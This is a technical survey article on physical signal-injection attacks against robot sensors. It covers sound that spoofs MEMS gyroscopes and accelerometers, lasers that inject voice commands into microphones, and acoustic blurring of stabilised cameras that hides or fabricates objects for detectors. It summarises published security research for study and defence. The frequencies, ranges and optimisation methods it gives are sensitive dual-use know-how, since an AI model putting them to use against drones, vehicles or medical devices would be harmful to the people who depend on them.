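# Cross-domain vulnerabilities between sensing and actuation in autonomous robots

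## How a sensor can answer to the wrong kind of signal

A robot's software depends on sensors, devices that turn a physical quantity such as light, sound or rotation into an electrical signal. Many sensors also respond to quantities they were not designed to measure. A microphone can produce a voltage when light falls on it, and a loud noise can make a gyroscope, which measures rotation, report a turn that did not happen. These are cases of *cross-domain coupling*, an unintended path by which a signal of one physical kind (sound, light, radio waves, magnetism, vibration, heat) affects a sensor or actuator meant for another. An actuator is a part that acts on the world, such as a motor or a valve.

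*Poltergeist* (Ji, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes how sound can make a camera's stabiliser blur the picture. Many cameras have a stabiliser that measures shake with small motion sensors, including gyroscopes, and shifts the lens or the image the opposite way. Sound of the right pitch vibrates the moving parts of a gyroscope, which then registers a rotation even when the camera is still. No component is broken, but the stabiliser's correction for this false rotation smears the picture, and software that looks for cars in it may miss one.

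### From the physical world to a number

In *SoK* (2020), short for "systematisation of knowledge", a label security researchers put on surveys, Yan, Shin and colleagues cite a count of more than 370 types of sensor. The types differ mainly in their first component. The electronics after it follow much the same sequence, so a weakness in a microphone's amplifier may well turn up in a thermometer's too. In a later survey also titled *SoK*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) include the data link and the power supply in the sequence.

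The first component is the *transducer*, which turns the physical quantity into an electrical signal. In most small motion sensors and microphones, it is a microelectromechanical (MEMS) device, a tiny moving structure etched in silicon, and anything that moves the structure produces a reading. Sound moves it most effectively through *resonance*: a structure driven near its natural frequency vibrates strongly, as a swing does under small, well-timed pushes. A transducer can also reach the limit of its range, which is called *saturation*. A light detector can release only so many electric charges, so its output stops rising past a certain brightness. Amplifiers also saturate, at a limit set by the supply voltage.

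A sensor's signal is weakest in the wire between the transducer and the amplifier. In *Ghost Talk*, Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues (2013) put a microphone's signal there at about one millivolt. Every conductor acts to some extent as an antenna, and a nearby low-power radio source can induce a few millivolts in it. Such unwanted voltages, whether from outside fields or from noise on a cable, are called *electromagnetic interference* (EMI). A few millivolts do not harm a digital circuit that works at 2 volts, but an analogue amplifier magnifies them along with the true signal. As a rule of thumb, a wire picks up radio waves best when it is about a quarter of a wavelength long, but Foo Kune and colleagues warn that this may not hold inside a sensor, where the parts at either end of the wire alter its behaviour.

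An ideal amplifier multiplies its input by a fixed number. Real amplifiers deviate from this, which is called *nonlinearity*, and a nonlinear circuit creates frequencies that were absent from its input. If a radio wave far too fast for the sensor to register rises and falls slowly in strength, the amplifier can extract that slow variation and pass it on, much as an AM radio recovers a voice. In a related effect called *rectification*, a nonlinear element converts an alternating signal, which should average out to zero, into a steady offset that looks like an ordinary reading. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2020) recounts an experiment in which radio waves sent through a thick wall raised an infant incubator's skin temperature reading by 3.4 °C or lowered it by 4.5 °C.

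A filter weakens signals outside the sensor's working frequencies but does not eliminate them, so a strong one leaves a remnant. If an amplifier has already turned a high-frequency signal into a low-frequency one, a filter placed after it cannot remove that signal. No filter helps against interference at the working frequencies themselves. Foo Kune and colleagues showed this on implantable heart devices, which filter their inputs well. Low-frequency interference of about 10 watts entered through the sensing leads and made the devices withhold pacing or deliver shocks at distances of 1 to 2 metres in open air. In a salt bath, which is closer to conditions in the human body, the distance fell to under 5 centimetres.

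The analogue-to-digital converter then measures the voltage at regular intervals and stores each value as a number. If the voltage oscillates several times between two measurements, the stored values trace a slow wave that never existed. This effect, called *aliasing*, can also make a spoked wheel on film seem to turn backwards. The converter's input stage weakens fast signals somewhat, but often only at frequencies well above the sampling rate. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen report tests on six converters from four manufacturers, and all six could turn a fast signal of varying strength into a slow one.

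From here on the reading is digital and travels over a data link to a processor. Cables can also act as antennas, and Xiao and colleagues list the communication cable among the places where researchers have exploited interference. Cryptography can protect the digital message but not the stages before it, because, as Giechaskiel and Rasmussen point out, there is no way to authenticate the measurement itself. Interference can also enter through the power supply, where fluctuations reach the amplifier and the converter directly. Xiao and colleagues add that spare sensors do not protect against interference that arrives by cable, since it can spread to all of them.

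Software at the end of the sensing chain receives a number with no information about how it was produced. Yan and colleagues call this a "Chain of Blind Trust", in which each component treats its input as valid. Actuators have the same weakness. *Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Actuator Systems* (2022) points out that an actuator simply converts energy and responds to whatever voltage arrives on its wires, which pick up interference like any others. There is less experimental evidence for attacks on actuators. In what Giechaskiel and Rasmussen describe as the first electromagnetic attack on actuators, the experimenters could turn a small servo motor in only one direction, and they had to wind one of its wires around the signal source.

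### Sorting the couplings

Xiao and colleagues, whose survey appeared as a preprint in August 2025 and at the NDSS security symposium in 2026, describe each component by how its inputs map to its outputs. The *intended mapping* is the one the component is designed for, such as a microphone turning audible sound into a recording. An *out-of-range mapping* involves the right kind of signal at the wrong strength or frequency, such as ultrasound that a microphone picks up or a laser that dazzles a camera. A *cross-field mapping* involves a different kind of signal, and corresponds to cross-domain coupling. Xiao and colleagues also count outward leaks as cross-field, such as a circuit that radiates traces of what it is measuring. These leaks matter for eavesdropping but don't change the sensor's reading.

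The distinction affects how much an attacker must know about the target. Nearly every light detector saturates, so an attacker can dazzle one without special knowledge of the model. To shake a gyroscope with sound, the attacker must match that particular gyroscope's resonant frequency, so Xiao and colleagues class such attacks as needing detailed knowledge of the target.

To cover the cross-field cases, they draw up a table with seven rows and seven columns, one for each kind of signal: acoustic, optical, mechanical, thermal, magnetic, electromagnetic and electrical. Each cell stands for a conversion from one kind to another. A sensor is open to a signal if some chain of conversions starts with that signal and ends in the electrical column, because only a voltage or current can become a reading. Some of the couplings already mentioned look like this:

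| Coupling | Path through the table |
|---|---|
| Sound shakes a gyroscope | sound → movement → voltage |
| Radio waves reach a sensor's wiring | radio waves → voltage |
| Laser light warms a microphone | light → heat → movement → voltage |

The table sorts by path, but two paths can lead to the same damage. In *Giving AI a Headache*, Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues (2026) used vibration from a loudspeaker to degrade the pictures from a webcam that has no stabiliser and so no gyroscope to disrupt. The vibration probably moved the focusing lens, which is light and loosely held. At the worst frequencies, the share of confident detections by an object-recognition program fell by nearly 10%. But the webcam was fixed rigidly to the loudspeaker, so the result is better evidence about vibration through a solid mount than about sound crossing a room.

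Knowing that a signal can reach a sensor doesn't tell us how strong its effect will be. MEMS sensors contain conductors that should act as antennas, yet Xiao and colleagues observe that ordinary EMI rarely disturbs them. They suspect the parts are too small, since a structure a few thousandths of a millimetre across would need waves of about that length, close to infrared light. Amplifiers drift with temperature, but Xiao and colleagues found no attack that uses heat as the incoming signal, since heat is hard to send over a distance and slow to change.

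### From laser light to a voltage

*Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) describes the longest path in the table. The researchers varied the brightness of a laser beam in step with a recorded voice and aimed it at the opening of a microphone. The microphone produced the same kind of signal as if someone had spoken, and voice assistants carried out the commands, in one test with the laser 110 metres away.

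A MEMS microphone contains a diaphragm about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, facing a fixed plate. Together they form a capacitor, a device that stores electric charge, and its capacity changes as the diaphragm moves. A chip beside it turns the change into a voltage. Sound normally moves the diaphragm, but a laser beam can also move it by heating it. The diaphragm is so thin that the heat spreads through it almost at once and passes into the air next to it. As the beam brightens and dims, this air expands and contracts, creating a pressure wave that pushes the diaphragm just as a voice would. The diaphragm may also bend because its layers expand by different amounts when heated. People have long known that light can make sound by heating a material. According to IEEE's *Photoacoustic effects*, Alexander Graham Bell reported in 1880 that flickering sunlight on a solid could produce an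 audible tone.

For some years it was unclear whether heat was responsible, because light striking a chip also releases electric charges directly. In *How Lasers Exploit Photoacoustic and Photoelectric Phenomena to Inject Signals*, Cyr, Sumaria and colleagues (2025) separated the effects in eight commercial microphones. They used lasers of several colours and a vacuum chamber, since thinner air weakens the heated-air effect and leaves the others largely unchanged. With blue light, which the diaphragm absorbs well, heated air was the dominant cause in seven of the eight. Infrared light passes through the diaphragm more easily and reaches the chip, where in six of the eight it produced signals between 2 and 100 times stronger than the heat effects did.

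The path through heat and movement that Xiao and colleagues use as their example is correct for blue light, but infrared light produces a voltage directly. A designer who knows about only one of these paths may block the wrong one. An opaque coating on the chip should block the infrared path, but it doesn't protect the diaphragm from warming.

### Accidents, injections and fake road signs

Much sensor interference of this kind is accidental, as when a mobile phone disturbs a pacemaker or loud machinery upsets a gyroscope. *Signal injection* means deliberately putting a false signal into a sensor or circuit from outside, by physical means. The physics is the same, but an accidental source hits a sensitive frequency only by chance, whereas an attacker can buy an identical device and test it to find one. A safety record under accidental interference is therefore weak evidence of how a sensor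 will handle deliberate interference.

A printed fake road sign belongs to neither group. The camera accurately records visible light at normal strength, but the software misinterprets the image. Yan and colleagues exclude such cases, giving the example of a hairdryer pointed at a thermocouple, a kind of electrical thermometer. The air near the sensor really is hot, so the reading is correct. A better-built sensor would not solve this problem. The system needs another check, such as a test for whether a finger on a fingerprint reader is alive. Xiao and colleagues exclude physical "adversarial examples", objects or patterns made to mislead image recognition, because they do not exploit a weakness in the sensor.

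The surveys do not entirely agree on which attacks belong in this category. Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of its own laser pulses, and an attacker can send it false pulses that resemble them. Yan and colleagues count this among attacks on sensor physics, while the other two surveys treat it as a false input within the sensor's normal band. Xiao and colleagues classify bright visible light used to dazzle a camera as an out-of-range signal, because its strength exceeds what the camera can handle. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen exclude it because cameras are designed to detect visible light.

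### How the subject formed

Giechaskiel and Rasmussen describe a recurring pattern in which engineers report accidental interference and security researchers turn it into an attack some years later. Medical researchers had long studied how phones and other equipment disturb implanted heart devices. Others had measured how gyroscopes degrade in loud noise before a team used sound to destabilise drones in 2015. The first deliberate electromagnetic case may date from 2009, when a paper on secure communication with implants mentioned in passing that a radio signal could produce a current in an ultrasound receiver as if it had received sound.

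In *Ghost Talk* (2013), Foo Kune and colleagues showed that weak, carefully chosen electromagnetic interference could make a sensor report something specific. With less than a tenth of a watt, they put speech and music into the microphones of consumer devices 1 to 2 metres away. Earlier work had dealt mostly with unintended sources of interference or with transmitters strong enough to disable equipment. By 2017, other groups had used sound to control accelerometers and ultrasound to control voice assistants. In 2018, Kevin Fu and Wenyuan Xu warned against trusting the physics of sensors. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen credit them with the term "transduction attack", one of several competing names for such attacks at the time.

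Confusion over names was one reason for the surveys that followed. In an article published online in 2019, Giechaskiel and Rasmussen traced the known cases to five causes: resonance, nonlinearity, inadequate filtering, poor shielding, and sampling or processing methods that worsen the problem. They also found that most proposed defences were only theoretical. Yan and colleagues modelled each stage of the signal chain as a mathematical function with an extra input for hostile noise. Many attacks could then be described in five steps or fewer, and because an attack needs all its steps, a designer can stop it by blocking any one of them.

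Xiao and colleagues are less hopeful about design alone. They consider it impractical to remove every imperfection from a sensor and recommend that designers concentrate on those an attacker could plausibly exploit. It is hard to say how many of these there are, because almost all the evidence comes from laboratories. In 2019, Giechaskiel and Rasmussen knew of no openly reported injection outside a laboratory. In 2025, Xiao and colleagues still judged that attacks using sound or radio waves were typically limited by short range and bulky, expensive equipment.

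## Sound that motion sensors read as movement

Drones, phones and self-balancing robots track their own movement with an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which combines gyroscopes to measure rotation and accelerometers to measure acceleration. In small devices, both are nearly always microelectromechanical (MEMS) sensors, which detect how a tiny mass moves on springs. Sound also pushes on the mass, usually far too weakly to matter, but sound at the mass's resonant frequency can make it swing enough for the sensor to register movement that never happened.

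### A mass on springs

An accelerometer, the simpler of the two sensors, has a mass held by springs inside a casing. When the casing speeds up, the mass lags behind and stretches the springs until they pull it along. The force on the mass equals its mass times its acceleration (F = ma), and a spring pulls back in proportion to its stretch (F = −kd, where k is the stiffness of the spring and d the displacement of the mass). Setting the two equal gives a = −kd/m. The displacement is therefore proportional to the acceleration, and the chip measures it as a change in capacitance between plates on the mass and plates on the frame.

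Anything else that moves an accelerometer's mass also produces a reading. In *WALNUT* (2017), Trippel, Weisse and colleagues studied how accelerometers respond to sound. They put one on a platform that shook 70 times a second and played a tone from a loudspeaker 10 centimetres above it. The loudspeaker hung clear of the platform so that its vibration could not reach the sensor through the mounting. The sensor's output was the sum of the platform's shaking and the shaking that the tone caused.

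The electronics in a gyroscope keep a mass vibrating along one line at its natural frequency. When the device turns, the Coriolis effect pushes the mass sideways with acceleration a = −2ω × v, where ω is the rate of rotation and v is the velocity of the mass, so a faster turn produces a wider sideways swing. This swing has the same frequency as the original vibration. Sound near that frequency can produce much the same swing even when the device is not turning.

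*KITE* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the natural frequencies of accelerometers are usually below 10,000 hertz (Hz, cycles per second), well within human hearing. Those of gyroscopes are between about 18,000 and 30,000 Hz, where most adults hear little or nothing.

How far the mass swings depends on the strength of the sound and on how closely its frequency matches the natural one. If the sound pushes with a peak force F₀ at frequency f, the swing reaches

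A = F₀ / (4π²m √((f₀² − f²)² + (2ζf₀f)²))

where f₀ is the natural frequency and ζ the damping ratio, a measure of how quickly the vibration dies away by itself. A steady push of the same force would move the mass by F₀/k. At resonance f equals f₀, the first term under the root vanishes, and the swing is 1/(2ζ) times as large as that. For an invented sensor with a damping ratio of 0.005, this factor is 100. A tone 1% off the natural frequency gets a factor of about 45, and a tone 10% off gets only about 5.

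At any one frequency the relation is linear, so doubling the sound pressure doubles the false reading. *Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026), a study of sound and drone camera mounts, starts from the same oscillator relation and fits a separate straight line for each resonance. The relation stays linear only until some part, such as the sensor's amplifier or the loudspeaker, reaches its limit.

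### How a fast tone becomes a slow reading

The mass vibrates as fast as the sound does, thousands of times a second. An IMU outputs readings much less often, typically tens or hundreds of times a second and seldom more than a thousand. Unless a filter removes the vibration first, aliasing makes it appear in the readings as a slower signal.

Suppose the converter takes f_s readings a second, so that reading number i comes at time i/f_s. A tone of frequency f then produces the readings

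V[i] = A sin(2πf·i/f_s + φ)

where φ, the *phase*, marks the point in the wave's cycle at which the first reading falls. Any frequency f can be split into a whole multiple of the sampling rate plus a remainder ε, which gives f = n f_s + ε, with n chosen to keep the remainder within half of f_s in either direction. Substituting this gives

V[i] = A sin(2πn·i + 2πε·i/f_s + φ) = A sin(2πε·i/f_s + φ)

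because 2πn·i is a whole number of full turns and leaves the sine unchanged. The readings are exactly those of a slow wave with the frequency

f_alias = |f − n f_s|

Nothing in them reveals n, so software that receives only these numbers cannot work out that the original wave was fast. An invented sensor that nominally takes 1,000 readings a second shows how much depends on small differences:

| Tone | True sampling rate | Nearest multiple | What the software receives |
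|---|---|---|---|
| 10,200 Hz | 1,000 per second | 10,000 Hz | a 200 Hz vibration |
| 10,001 Hz | 1,000 per second | 10,000 Hz | a slow 1 Hz sway |
| 10,000 Hz | 1,000 per second | 10,000 Hz | a constant offset |
| 10,000 Hz | 1,000.1 per second | 10,001 Hz | a slow 1 Hz sway |

A slower alias does more harm in a gyroscope because a robot computes its heading by adding up rotation over time. Over half a cycle, a false rotation of peak rate A shifts the computed heading by A/(πf_alias), and the other half shifts it back. With a peak of 10 degrees per second, the 200 Hz vibration shifts the heading by less than 0.02 degrees, but the 1 Hz sway shifts it by about 3 degrees. A constant offset shifts the heading in only one direction, so the error keeps growing. The offset depends on the phase at which the readings sample the wave, and is largest at the peaks and zero where the wave crosses zero.

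In the last row of the table, a clock error of one part in ten thousand is enough to turn the constant offset back into a sway. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2018) prove in *Injected and Delivered* that, in general, a drift of Δ in the sampling rate shifts the alias by −nΔ. Gao and colleagues logged the motion sensors in seven volunteers' phones for two weeks at a nominal 50 readings a second, and found that the true rate varied within a range of 0.3 Hz. For a 20,000 Hz tone at that sampling rate, n is 400, so a drift of 0.01 Hz moves the alias by 4 Hz.

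A steady false reading obtained this way is therefore short-lived. Trippel and colleagues could hold one for only a second or two on accelerometers with built-in converters, which did not take readings at precise intervals. On accelerometers connected to a more precise external converter, it lasted for tens of seconds. Because precise timing makes a false reading easier to sustain, some proposed defences deliberately make the sampling irregular.

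### An offset from the amplifier

Sound can also produce a constant offset without aliasing. At resonance the mass may swing much further than the designers allowed for, producing a signal too large for the amplifier. The amplifier then cuts off the tops and bottoms of the wave, which is called *clipping*. If it clips both sides equally, the wave still averages zero, but unequal clipping shifts the average. For example, if the output can only range from −2 to +1 volts, a very strong wave spends about half its time near each limit and averages about −0.5 volts.

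The filter after the amplifier removes the fast vibration but leaves its average, an offset that looks like steady acceleration. Trippel and colleagues compare the output to that of a chip on a rocket during launch. The offset exists before the converter takes a reading, so clock drift cannot disrupt it, and they could maintain these false readings indefinitely.

Milder distortion has a similar effect. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen show that if an amplifier's response contains a squared term, a₂v², a wave of amplitude v̂ produces a constant offset of a₂v̂²/2. Doubling the sound pressure therefore makes the offset four times as large. The diodes that protect a converter's input from static electricity can also shift the average, because they cut off voltages outside the permitted range.

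### From falling drones to steered devices

Before they brought down a drone with sound in 2015, Son, Shin and colleagues tested gyroscopes on their own. In *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*, they tested 15 models from four manufacturers in an echo-free chamber, with a speaker 10 centimetres away. Seven resonated. A gyroscope's readings should hardly vary at rest, but at resonance they fluctuated up to 31 times as much as in silence.

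They then built two drones, each with one of the affected gyroscopes, and mounted a small speaker 10 centimetres above it. One drone lost control and fell in all 20 trials. The other flew normally. Its gyroscope resonated only for rotation about the vertical axis, and the drone also had a magnetometer, an electronic compass, to measure its heading. Counting the gyroscopes that resonate therefore overstates how many vehicles sound can bring down. In *Un-Rocking Drones* (2023), Jeong, Kim and colleagues later traced the path of such false readings through the flight controller to the motors and looked for ways to recover.

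The fluctuation in these tests was enough to make a drone fall, but the researchers could not steer it. Trippel and colleagues wanted to make sensors output readings they had chosen. They tested 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers at about 110 decibels, again from 10 centimetres. In 15 models (75%) sound made the readings fluctuate, and in 13 (65%) it shifted them to a constant false value. Most of the unaffected models were larger than the others. To demonstrate control, the team made the readings of several sensors trace the letters of the word "WALNUT".

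With a five-dollar speaker, they also added false steps to a fitness tracker at a rate of 3,000 an hour. They then used a music file playing on a phone to disturb the phone's own accelerometer, which an app was using to steer a toy car. IEEE Spectrum's *Smartphone Accelerometers Can Be Fooled by Sound Waves* quotes an outside expert who called the flaw "not something that would keep me awake at night". An attacker would have to follow the car's owner with a loudspeaker or make the phone play the file. The expert's judgement is fair for the toy car, but it is a poor guide to the risk from machines in which a false reading can hurt someone.

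Tu and colleagues tested 25 complete products, including self-balancing scooters, camera stabilisers, phones and virtual-reality headsets. They could not see the sensor's readings, so they inferred them from how each device reacted. Clock drift made it hard to hold the false reading constant, so they used its slow oscillation instead. They changed the loudness or pitch of the sound in step with the oscillation, so that most of the false rotation went one way and the heading error built up. A phone lying still half a metre from the speaker recorded 1,008 degrees of rotation, almost three full turns, in about 25 seconds.

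Sound affected 23 of the 25 products, and the researchers could steer 17 of them in a chosen direction. Two more responded very weakly, and four could only be disrupted. Gyroscopes gave more control than accelerometers, probably because most devices calculate their heading mainly from the gyroscope and use the accelerometer to make slow corrections. In the camera stabilisers, corrections based on the accelerometer's gravity measurements limited how far a false tilt could grow. But one self-balancing robot was vulnerable through its accelerometer. It stopped and fell over even though sound had no effect on its gyroscope.

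The researchers tested the scooters under conditions that favoured the attack, with the wheels off the ground and no rider, and note that a rider's movements could counteract the effect. Tuning the sound by hand to a particular device usually took 10 to 60 seconds.

Gao and colleagues corrected for clock drift by measuring it during the attack and adjusting the tone to match. In a quiet room, with the speaker 2 metres from a bare sensor chip, they aimed for a false rotation of 2 degrees per second. The readings averaged 2.03, with a standard deviation of 0.08. When they physically turned the chip at 2 degrees per second, the readings averaged 1.99, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Software that looked only for unusual noise would have found almost no difference between the false rotation and the real one.

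They also showed that sound disturbs an accelerometer along the direction the sound travels, but disturbs a gyroscope about the axes perpendicular to that direction. With three speakers placed around a stationary phone, they could confine up to 99% of the vibration energy to a chosen axis.

### How far the sound reaches

The longest range Xiao and colleagues found for sound affecting sensors other than microphones is 7.7 metres. That figure comes from a phone tested by Tu and colleagues, who also recorded 7.8 metres for a small robot. Both figures are the greatest distances at which they could detect any effect, and steering worked only at about half or a third of that distance, depending on the method. Among the 17 products they could steer, the median distance for a detectable effect was 2.4 metres, which implies a steering range of roughly 1 metre.

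Sound pressure halves each time the distance doubles, a loss of 6 decibels. Son and colleagues used this rule to estimate the range of their attack. The drone fell at about 108.5 decibels, a level their small speaker could deliver up to 17 centimetres away. By the same rule, a commercial long-range loudspeaker rated at 140 decibels at 1 metre could deliver that level up to 37.58 metres away. They did not test this, and the rule ignores absorption by the air, which matters most at high frequencies. Tu and colleagues calculate that eight identical speakers working exactly in step would reach eight times as far as one. Physics therefore does not rule out a longer range than the 7.7 metres researchers have tried with modest equipment.

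An attacker must also know the resonant frequency. Trippel et al., Tu et al. and Gao et al. all assume that the attacker can study an identical device beforehand. This helps only if devices of the same model behave alike, which they mostly do. Trippel et al. tested two samples of each accelerometer and saw no difference between them. Son et al. tested 12 chips of one gyroscope model, and the responses of all 12 peaked within the same band, about 5% wide, although they varied in strength.

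Even a part number does not reliably predict which frequencies will affect a gyroscope. Tu and colleagues later found this same gyroscope model in a phone and a powered screwdriver, where it responded at more than twice the frequency that Son and colleagues had reported. Son and colleagues had tested frequencies that high and listed no resonance there, so the manufacturer may have changed the design between batches. Their tests also missed resonances in five gyroscopes that seemed immune but had resonant frequencies listed in their datasheets. The researchers suspect that the steps between their test tones were too wide, so a sensor that passes such a test may still have a very narrow resonance.

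The casing also affects how a sensor responds to sound, in ways that are hard to predict. Tu and colleagues found the same gyroscope model in a phone and a screwdriver. It responded at up to 5.8 metres in the phone but only 2.6 metres in the screwdriver. Another screwdriver responded only after they removed its outer panel. Son and colleagues had expected one phone to withstand their attack because of its compact casing. Three years later, Tu and colleagues detected a response in that phone model at 5.6 metres, using a different frequency.

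The target's movement is a harder obstacle for an attacker. At 20,000 Hz, a sound wave in air is only about 1.7 centimetres long, so a drone that drifts by less than a centimetre can flip the false rotation reading from left to right. Real rotation also acts on the vibration caused by the sound, which adds noise to the reading. Gao and colleagues could compensate for simple, predictable movement, such as that of a robot that only rolls back and forth. Sound from a distance could disrupt the sensors of a freely flying drone but could not steer it.

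In tests, changing a drone's route required attaching a small sound-emitting device to its shell. This keeps the source at a fixed distance from the sensor and lets the sound travel through solid material. In separate tests with phones, sound sent this way still affected the sensors after travelling through more than a metre of metal, glass or plastic sheet, and through 32 centimetres of a solid wooden table top. But an attacker must first get close enough to the drone to attach the device. Li and colleagues, whose 2026 experiments targeted drone cameras, also describe an attached source as the most reliable option during flight.

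## Sound that blurs a camera and misleads object detection

A false rotation reading can bring down a drone, and it can also blur a camera's picture. Software that detects people or cars in the blurred picture may miss them, mistake them for something else, or detect objects that aren't there.

### How a stabiliser comes to blur the picture

A camera's image sensor adds up the light that reaches each pixel during a short period called the exposure. If the camera turns during the exposure, light from one point in the scene moves across several pixels and leaves a streak. A stabiliser prevents this by making an opposite movement. Ji and colleagues describe three kinds. An optical stabiliser shifts the lens or the image sensor, a mechanical one turns the whole camera in a gimbal (a motorised mount), and an electronic one corrects the picture in software. All three commonly rely on an IMU to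 measure the shake.

When the camera is still but the IMU reports a rotation, the stabiliser's correction moves the image and streaks it. This also happens when the camera is moving. The IMU then reports the sum of the true and false motion, so the stabiliser cancels the true motion, but its correction for the false motion still blurs the image.

For a small false turn to the left or right, the length of the smear in pixels is

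s = ωTf

where ω is the false rotation rate in radians per second, T is the exposure time, and f is the focal length, here the distance from lens to image sensor counted in pixel widths. Take a false rotation of 0.5 radians per second, an exposure of 10 milliseconds and a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The stabiliser turns the view by 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 radians, about 0.3 degrees, which smears the picture by 0.005 × 1,000 = 5 pixels. That hardly alters a nearby car 200 pixels wide, but it is half the width of a distant pedestrian who covers 10 pixels. In dim light the camera needs a longer exposure, and at 40 milliseconds the same false reading gives a 20-pixel smear.

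The formula applies to stabilisers that move something during the exposure. A purely electronic stabiliser adjusts the image after the exposure, so a false reading should make the picture jump or warp rather than blur.

### Three patterns of blur

In *Poltergeist*, Ji and colleagues wanted to predict the blur that a given false reading would produce. They assume a perfect stabiliser, whose correction is exactly equal and opposite to the motion the IMU reports. From this they work out how far each pixel travels during the exposure, and average the picture along the way:

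B(i, j) = (1/(n + 1)) Σ X(i + u_k, j + v_k), for k = 0 to n

Here X is the sharp picture, B is the blurred one, and (u_k, v_k) is the displacement of the pixel at moment k. The blurred picture is an average of n + 1 displaced copies of the sharp one. The displacement follows one of three patterns, or a mixture of them, depending on which false reading the sound produces.

| False reading | Pattern of blur | Length of the smear |
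|---|---|---|
| Acceleration sideways or up and down | Linear: every pixel moves the same way by the same amount | f a T² / 2u |
| Acceleration towards or away from the scene | Radial: pixels move along lines through the centre of the picture | r a T² / 2u |
| Rotation about the line of sight | Rotational: pixels move along arcs | r ω T |

In these formulas, a is the false acceleration, u is the distance to the scene, and r is the pixel's distance from the centre of the picture or of the rotation. The model leaves out left-right and up-down turns because they would bring in scenery from outside the frame. The 5-pixel example involves these turns, but over a few pixels their effect is almost the same as a linear smear.

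Putting numbers into the table shows that the false readings differ greatly in strength. With the same camera and a scene 10 metres away, a 5-pixel linear smear needs a false acceleration of 1,000 metres per second squared, about 100 times gravity. At an exposure of a tenth of a second, it needs an acceleration about equal to gravity, because the smear grows with the square of the exposure time. False rotation is therefore the more plausible cause of blur in daylight. Ji and colleagues restrict both kinds of false reading to what sound can achieve but give no figures for these limits, so it is hard to tell how many of their simulated blurs a loudspeaker could reproduce.

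### The search for a misleading blur

An object detector is a program that draws a box around each object it finds, names the object's class and attaches confidence scores. It reports the object only if the scores are high enough. Ji and colleagues looked for blurs that would hide an object, create one that was absent, or alter the class of one that was present. For hiding, they searched for the false readings that minimise

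w₁ S_box S_class + w₂ ‖Δ‖

where S_box is the detector's confidence that the box holds an object, S_class its confidence in the class, and ‖Δ‖ the amount by which the blur changes the picture. The weights w₁ and w₂ set the balance between the two terms. The second term favours mild blurs, which take less sound to produce. For creating, the search instead rewards high confidence in a region that overlaps no existing box, and for altering it rewards a new class in a box that still covers the original object.

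The researchers treated the detector as a black box and used only its output. They used Bayesian optimisation, in which they tried some blurs, fitted a statistical model of how the score depends on the false readings, and used the model to choose the next blur.

They ran this search on 200 images from each of two road-scene datasets, BDD100K and KITTI. The detectors were YOLO (V3, V4 and V5), Faster R-CNN, and the detector in Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. For the physical tests, they mounted a Samsung phone with both optical and electronic stabilisation in a car, put a loudspeaker about 10 centimetres from the phone, and drove through a city at 20 to 30 kilometres per hour. They then ran Faster R-CNN on the recorded video.

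| Aim | Simulated blur | Phone in a moving car |
|---|---|---|
| Hide a chosen object | 100% | 98.3% (95.2–100% by scene) |
| Create any relevant road object | 87.9% | not tested |
| Create an object of a chosen class | 16.6–46.2% by detector and collection | 43.7% (17.1–75.7% by scene) |
| Turn a road object into an irrelevant one, or the reverse | 95.1% | not tested separately |
| Turn an object into one of a chosen class | 16.6–34.1% by detector and collection | 43.1% (15.0–81.4% by scene) |

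The figures of 87.9% and 95.1% cover the four detectors other than Apollo's. Success rates in the car were about half as high, but there the researchers tried to produce one particular class in each scene, which is much harder than producing any road object. The gap therefore doesn't by itself show that real sound works less well than simulation. For Faster R-CNN, the simulated rate for creating a chosen class was 37.9% on one collection and 40.9% on the other, close to the 43.7% in the car.

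The physical evidence consists of only 12 five-second videos, one for each aim in each of four scenes. Neighbouring frames among the 1,800 look much alike, so the 98.3% success rate for hiding rests on four cases rather than 600 independent ones. For each case, the team first took a clear picture of the scene, calculated a blur for it on a remote server, and began recording once the sound had settled. However, a car at 25 kilometres per hour covers about 35 metres in five seconds, so a blur calculated for one view had to keep working as the view changed. Hiding still worked well, but creating a truck in a city lane succeeded in only 17.1% of frames.

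The researchers needed about 10 watts to produce a false rotation of 0.5 radians per second from 1.1 metres away. The driving tests used 8 to 10 watts from about a tenth of that distance, where the sound pressure should be roughly ten times as high, so they don't show that the same blurs would work from a metre away. Ordinary noise seems to pose little danger, since speech, white noise and off-resonance tones at comparable volumes barely changed the phone's motion readings.

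*Adversarial Computer Vision via Acoustic Manipulation of Camera Sensors* (Cheng, Ji and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of this work, keeps the three aims and the five object detectors and adds two lane detectors, UFLD and LaneAF, which find the markings that a vehicle steers by. The direction of the blur should matter more for lane detectors than for car detectors, because blur along a painted line leaves it almost unchanged, while blur across it makes it wider and fainter.

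### A printed patch that waits for the sound

Blur alone gives an attacker poor control over which object the detector reports. *TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2023) adds a printed pattern to give the attacker more control. Existing "adversarial patches", printed patterns that make a detector misread whatever carries them, affect every passing vehicle, so somebody is likely to notice them. The new patch misleads the detector only when sound has blurred the picture in a particular way.

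Ji and colleagues had calculated the best blur first and then tried to produce it with sound. Zhu and colleagues found that sound cannot produce every calculated blur, partly because two axes of a gyroscope often share a resonant frequency and respond together. They therefore reversed the order. They played sounds that were easy to produce, compared clear and blurred pictures to measure the strength and direction of the smear, and designed the patch around it. A computer adjusted the patch to minimise

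L = L_blurred + λL_sharp + αL_smooth + βL_look

The first term is small when the patch misleads the detector in a blurred picture, and the second is small when the patch has no effect in a sharp picture. The third keeps neighbouring colours similar so that the pattern survives printing, and the fourth makes the patch resemble an ordinary image such as a cartoon character. During this process the program resized, rotated and recoloured the patch at random to prepare it for different distances, angles and light.

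In simulation, an attack counted as successful only if the patch misled the detector when the image was blurred and did not when it was unblurred. By this measure, hiding attacks succeeded in 88.4% of cases and creating attacks in 91.9% against YOLO V3, YOLO V5 and Faster R-CNN. Altering attacks succeeded in 85.7% of cases against eight image classifiers, which name the main object in a picture without locating it. Success varied widely by class. For one classifier, attempts to make it report a traffic light succeeded over 99% of the time, while attempts to make it report a trolleybus almost never succeeded.

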